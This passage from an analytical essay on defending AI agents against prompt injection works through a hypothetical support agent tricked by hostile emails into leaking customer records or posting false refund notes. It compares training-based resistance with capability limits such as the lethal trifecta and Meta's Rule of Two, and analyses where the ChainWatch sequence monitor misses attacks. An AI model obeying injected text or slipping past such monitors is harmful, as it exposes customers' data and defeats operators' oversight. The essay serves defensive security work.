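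The small network in Sheyner and colleagues' paper is a good example, because they say they chose its probabilities arbitrarily. The intruder wants to take over the database machine unnoticed. The best route goes through the other machine, and the only step on it that the detection system can see escapes notice 20% of the time. The paper compares two extra monitors:

| Added monitor | Probability that the intruder succeeds unnoticed |
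|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| On the connection between the two machines | 0.025 |
| On the database machine | 0.16 |

Sheyner and colleagues conclude that, other things being equal, monitoring the connection is more effective. Once the connection is monitored, the intruder does better to take a different route and attack the database machine directly. One step of that attack goes undetected half the time and the next, a remote login, 5% of the time, so the probability that both go undetected is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025.

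If the system detected only 60% of the intruder's remote logins instead of 95%, this direct route would succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Monitoring the connection would not lower that probability, while monitoring the database machine would lower it to 0.16. The database monitor is the better choice whenever the detection rate is below 68%. Ordinary users also log in remotely, so a system that flagged 95% of such intrusions could raise many false alarms. The ranking of the two monitors therefore depends on the detection rate, which is one of the least certain inputs.

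The healthcare ranking is also fragile. On the prompt-injection path, precondition-first scores 1.62 and guardrails-first scores 2.22, where lower is better. But the study includes human approval only in the combined portfolio. Adding it to guardrails-first would lower that score to 1.62 too, though human approval is the most expensive control, at level 4.

The ranking reverses if indirect injection doesn't need any of the five footholds. The study's tree requires the attacker to control the user's prompt channel first, even when the hostile text arrives through a poisoned knowledge base. But an outsider who can edit the knowledge base doesn't need a clinician's account or computer. If the analyst moved indirect injection to its own branch, hardening the footholds would leave it at 3.89, while the guardrails would still reduce it to 2.22. The same applies to the support agent, because stronger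 staff logins don't stop a stranger from sending an email.

The following table shows the probability of at least one disclosure by the support agent in ten emails under different assumptions. In the row where the email always or never works, halving F means halving the chance that it always works. The two forgotten routes in the last rows work independently of the known ones.

| Assumption | Halve F | Close X1 | Close X1 and X2 | Limit database role |
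|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 40% | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| The chat exit works 30% of the time, not 40% | 38% | 36% | 0 | 0 |
| The two exits never both work | 49% | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| The email always or never sways the model | 10% | 19% | 0 | 0 |
| A forgotten exit works 30% of the time | 44% | 58% | 36% | 0 |
| A forgotten search of old emails finds other customers' data 40% of the time | 43% | 48% | 0 | 40% |

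The ranking of halving F and closing X1 changes from row to row. With the original values, they would be equally good if the chat exit worked one time in three. That is too close to the assumed 40% for the company to rely on the difference between the two controls. If these were its only options, it should choose by price or test the exits first.

Limiting the database role and closing both exits each do better than either partial control in every row. Which of the two is better depends on what the analyst has overlooked. Using both protects a company if the analyst has missed only an exit or only the old emails, because the limited role keeps records from reaching the missed exit and the closed exits keep the old emails from getting out. If the analyst has missed both, the risk over ten emails is about 20%.

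## Stopping the entry or limiting the damage

A company can protect the support agent's customer records by making the model less likely to obey a hostile email (F), or by restricting what the model can reach and send if it does obey (R and the exits). Security specialists disagree about which a company should mainly rely on.

### The case for stopping injection

All 36 attacks in the survey by Brodt and colleagues began with an injection. A model that reliably ignored the attacker's email would prevent the leak and the false refund. It would also stop attacks through any tool or exit that the analyst forgot to include in the graph.

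When developers train a model to resist attacks, they also help protect people who can't redesign their systems. An employee who connects an assistant to her email, calendar and files has probably never mapped how data flows between them, but she benefits from the training without doing anything.

OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described this approach in October 2025, when the company launched its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes in *Prompt injection*, Stuckey writes that OpenAI trained the model with rewards for ignoring malicious instructions, added overlapping safeguards and built systems to detect and block attacks. The long-term goal is an agent that people can trust as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Willison is otherwise skeptical, but he sees an advantage in OpenAI running the service for everyone, because it can notice a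 new attack on one user and quickly block it for the rest.

Training has produced results. Anthropic reported, for example, that single attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. The model is also the only defense against some harms. If hostile text gets an assistant to give its user bad advice, removing the assistant's tools won't help, because the advice itself does the damage.

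### The case for assuming that it succeeds

Van hamme and colleagues compare prompt injection to code injection because the attacker's text runs with the agent's abilities. They argue that defenses can make injection less likely but can't eliminate it, so the agent's tools and permissions determine how bad an attack can be. David C suggests that developers assess a tool by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to it. The safeguards should then be ordinary program code, which limits the agent's actions whatever the model outputs.

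A low success rate per attack gives little protection if attackers can keep trying. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls a product that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. Willison reports that researchers who adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaking got past most of them over 90% of the time. By contrast, a database that returns only the email sender's record protects everyone else's records, however the attacker words the email.

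David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. While reading a customer's email, the support agent could look up only that customer's record. It also couldn't post in the staff chat, since customers can't, so the rule would prevent both the leak and the false refund note. The company would need another way for the agent to refer questions to staff, such as a form with fixed choices.

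The history of SQL injection is also an argument for building in such limits early. These attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. David C notes that better defaults came only after a decade of breaches, and fears that companies now adding language models to most of their software will repeat this pattern.

### What each side concedes

In the same post, Stuckey calls prompt injection an unsolved problem. He recommends running the Atlas agent without access to the user's accounts unless the task requires it, which limits the damage an injection can do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells companies that "instructions alone are a weak defense" and advises them never to let outside text alone authorize an important action. A second model may review the agent's actions, but it shouldn't be the only protection against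 actions that must not happen automatically.

Writers who focus on limiting the damage still discuss ways to make entry harder. David C recommends marking outside text as data, which makes injection harder, and warns mainly against products that claim to stop injection altogether and filters for known phrases. Brodt and colleagues tell developers to assume that attackers will get in, but also review eight kinds of defense against the first two stages.

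So almost everyone recommends both. They still disagree about agents that read strangers' text, have access to private data and can send messages out, with only the model's resistance to prevent a leak. The second view rules these agents out, however well the model does in tests. The first would allow them once models are good enough, though Stuckey doesn't claim they are.

### Two rules for breaking the path

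Toxic flow analysis searches for what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: untrusted content, access to private data and a way to send data out. He advises users never to combine all three. In an attack graph, every path to stolen data needs all three, so removing any one cuts every path. In the support agent's graph, they correspond to E, R and the pair of exits X1 and X2, which are three of the four minimal cut sets. His advice leaves out the fourth, F, because he assumes that the model will obey the attacker's instructions.

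Blocking data exfiltration works only if every route out is blocked. Willison reports that vendors usually fixed data-theft flaws this way, but also that tools can send data out in almost limitless ways.

The trifecta covers only data theft, so it misses both the false refund and destructive actions. An agent can delete the customer database without sending anything to anyone.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more of these harms. It gives an agent three possible properties:

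- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes the state of something or communicates externally.

An agent should have at most two of these in one session. If it needs all three, it needs human supervision or some other reliable check. Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until research produces a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, which leaves open the possibility that the first view will eventually prove right.

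The support agent has all three properties, so the company would have to remove one:

| Property removed | Change to the support agent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads email only from senders the company trusts | It sends a customer the record of someone with the same name |
| B | It loses access to the customer database | It posts a false refund note in the staff chat |
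| C | An employee approves every message | The employee approves a bad one, or hostile text makes the agent overload the database with queries |

The second row shows a weakness that Willison noticed soon after praising the rule. Meta's diagram labeled the combination of A and C "safe", but an agent that acts on a stranger's text can do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every system that matters, and that an agent without B can therefore change only unimportant things. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

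The reply answers the objection, but the rule then depends on someone's list of sensitive systems. That list might omit the support agent's staff chat because it looks like a place for notes, even though employees pay refunds based on what they read there. An attack graph would include the connection between the chat and the refund if the analyst had drawn the refund as an outcome.

The rule can also be too strict. If the database returns only the sender's record, the agent still has all three properties because it reads strangers' email, handles private data and sends replies, even though the path to other customers' records is gone. Unlike David C's rule about privileges, this rule is based on the agent's capabilities, not on whether the recipient is entitled to the data.

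Meta allows an agent to change its configuration partway through a session. For example, it might search the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens any internal systems. Hostile text from the web could still be in its context, but the agent could no longer send anything out. Another option is to start a new session with an empty context, but that wouldn't help if the agent saved the hostile text to memory and loaded it again. An analyst should therefore treat memory written after exposure to untrusted text as untrusted.

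Meta lists further limits. The rule doesn't prevent the agent's own mistakes or false statements in its answers, and a user may approve a request without reading it. The rule also fits poorly with agents that work in the background, because nobody is around to approve their actions.

### Defenses at each stage

A company that wants to limit the damage needs defenses for the later stages of an attack. Brodt and colleagues rate 21 kinds of defense by where they operate, how much usefulness they cost, and how much work they take to install and keep up. These are some of their ratings:

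| Stage | Defense | Layer | Loss of usability | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Filtering incoming text | Around the model | Low | High |
| Initial access | Fixing the plan before reading outside text | Application design | Medium | Low |
| Initial access | Processing instructions and data separately | Application design | High | Medium |
| Privilege escalation | Training the model to resist | Model | Low | Low to high |
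| Privilege escalation | Marking outside text as data | Around the model | Low | Low |
| Persistence | Resetting the system regularly | Outside the application | High | Low |
| Persistence and actions on objective | Asking a person to confirm | Application design | Medium | Low |
| Lateral movement | Detecting text that copies itself | Around the model | Low | High |
| Lateral movement | Allowing only the tools each step needs | Application design | Medium | Medium |
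| Actions on objective | Running actions in a sandbox | Outside the application | High | Low |
| Actions on objective | Checking actions against the authorized goal | Application design | Low | Low |
| Actions on objective | Planting marked data that reveals a leak | Outside the application | Low | Low |

Upkeep is high if a defense needs updating for new attacks, as filters do, and medium if it needs updating only for new features. The upkeep for training varies because a model trained on examples of attacks needs retraining when new attacks appear, while one trained to rank its sources of instructions doesn't.

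The researchers found seven defenses against actions on objective, but only three each against command and control and lateral movement, and none against reconnaissance. One of the three against command and control is the same filtering used at initial access.

The gap at lateral movement is probably the most serious, because that stage was much more common in the surveyed attacks than the other two, and attackers can usually skip those. Reconnaissance is also hard to prevent, because the model needs information about which tools it has.

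Brodt and colleagues say that fixed policies can prevent violations, and that these reduce usability by a little or a lot depending on the policy. The support agent's limited database role is one such policy, and most customers would never notice it. Brodt and colleagues also conclude that every defense that prevents a stage outright greatly reduces usability. This is true of the two defenses they class as purely preventive, separate processing and sandboxing, but not of every fixed policy.

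These ratings are all the researchers' judgments, not measurements, and none of them reflects how many attacks a defense stops. Marking outside text as data gets the best rating for usability, installation and upkeep, so a company that chose defenses by these ratings would start with it, even if it hardly ever worked. The low ratings for checking an action against the authorized goal also look optimistic, because the checker has to know what the task requires, which is hard to specify in advance, and it will block legitimate work whenever it gets this wrong.

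### Alarms for suspicious sequences

Assuming that attacks will get in also makes detection more important. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. In a successful attack, though, every call may look ordinary, such as looking up a record or sending an email. Sequence detection raises an alarm when such calls occur in a suspicious order.

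Security researchers have long done this for ordinary networks. Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026), in *ChainWatch*, propose a version for agents that use MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools. Their design places a program between the agent and its tools, where it would process each call as follows:

1. It describes the call with 20 numbers. These cover the kind of action, how sensitive the details are, whether the data came from an earlier call, the timing, and signs of tampering in the result.
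2. It assigns the call to one of six stages: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement or exfiltration.
3. It compares the last ten calls with five suspicious patterns.

The second step uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring something unobservable from a series of observations. Here the unobservable thing is the attack's current stage. The model has five parts:

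*λ = (S, Σ, A, B, π)*

*S* is the set of stages and *Σ* the set of possible observations. *A* contains the probabilities of moving from one stage to another, *B* the probabilities of each observation at each stage, and *π* the probabilities of starting at each stage. A call that could belong to either of two stages is more likely to be assigned to the one that usually follows the preceding stage.

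The five patterns lead to different responses:

| Pattern | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent explores its tools, then immediately reads sensitive data | Warning |
| Sensitive data moves while the agent uses two or more servers | Warning |
| The attack jumps ahead by two or more stages | Warning |
| The agent reads something at a late stage and sends it out within five calls | Block |
| The agent changes a configuration at a late stage | Block |

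Narayan and colleagues published the design in July 2026 and haven't yet tested it on real data. They traced five known or illustrative attacks through it by hand, choosing plausible values for the 20 numbers, and concluded that it would raise an alarm for all five. This shows that the patterns can describe those attacks, but not that working software would assign the right stages or that harmless sessions wouldn't also match the patterns.

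False alarms could be a serious problem. In one of the five attacks, an agent checks a bank balance, lists the payees, adds a new one and transfers money to it. The agent would make the same four calls if a customer asked it to pay a new plumber. The support agent reads a record and sends out part of it whenever it gives someone a parcel's delivery date, so the fourth pattern might block its normal work. Narayan and colleagues warn that the pattern involving several servers, in particular, could flag legitimate business tasks.

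Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 emails are hostile and, as in the earlier calculation, about 1.4 of those lead the agent to read other customers' records. A detector that caught all of those cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the other emails would raise about 101 alarms, of which about 100 would be false. If each alarm blocked a reply, staff would have to answer about 100 innocent customers.

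A more informative signal for the support agent would be whose record it read, but the 20 numbers don't include that. ChainWatch does check for unusually large results, so it might detect the theft of four thousand records but miss the theft of one.

Some attacks skip stages, and the design only partly allows for this. One of the five examples steals passwords and keys without first building trust, and the first pattern catches it. But the statistical model treats jumps of more than two stages as unlikely, and two of the five examples contain a jump of three. The software might therefore assign one of those calls to an intermediate stage and miss the jump. In another example, an attacker redirects someone's private WhatsApp messages. The researchers report that this would raise the highest level of alert, but they list only the jump as a matching pattern, which under their rules triggers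 a warning but doesn't block the call.

An attack can also be too short or too long to detect this way. The false refund needs only one call after the agent reads the email, so there is hardly any sequence to examine. An attack that plants a memory in one session and uses it in another would fall outside a window of ten calls.

Fixed rules about where information may go are an alternative to statistical detection. Ji and colleagues built a system that labels every agent, tool and database and tracks how information moves between them. It then follows a written policy to allow an action, block it or ask the user. For example, a policy could treat a payment differently if the payee's account number came from a stranger's email. In the researchers' own tests, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed as many tasks as it did without protection. An older system that isolates each tool wrongly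 flagged up to 20% of tasks requiring several tools, and its task success rate fell by up to 34%. The researchers assumed in their tests that the tools themselves were trustworthy, and somebody still has to write the policies.

### What would decide between them

The first thing to find out about a particular agent is the worst result it can produce before an independent check. OpenAI's guide for companies calls this the maximum completed effect. A company can reasonably rely on the model's resistance if the worst result is a clumsy draft that an employee will read anyway, but the model has to be extremely resistant if the agent could disclose every customer's record, which nobody can undo.

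A company can estimate how resistant its support agent must be to hostile emails. Suppose that attackers send the agent 1,000 such emails a year, that the attempts are independent, and that the company will accept a 10% chance of a disclosure that year. Each email can then have at most about a 0.01% chance of success, a twentieth of Anthropic's single-attempt figure for Claude Opus 5. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the company would need about 30,000 test attacks without a single success. It would also have to test against attackers who adapt, and repeat the tests for every new model.

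A fixed control is much easier to test. A tester can bypass the model, request another customer's record directly through the agent's account, and check whether the database blocks the request. It is harder for the company to know every way the agent can reach the data. It probably can for a support agent with four tools, but probably not for an agent that writes its own programs or lets employees add tools whenever they like. The model's resistance matters more for that second kind of agent, because it is the only defense on paths nobody has mapped.

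The company also needs to measure how much legitimate work each control blocks. For the support agent, the limited database role adds about 25 hours of staff work per 10,000 emails, a modest amount for closing the path to other customers' records. An assistant that handles whatever its owner asks might lose most of its value under equally strict limits. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool if the company can accept neither those limits nor the risk without them.
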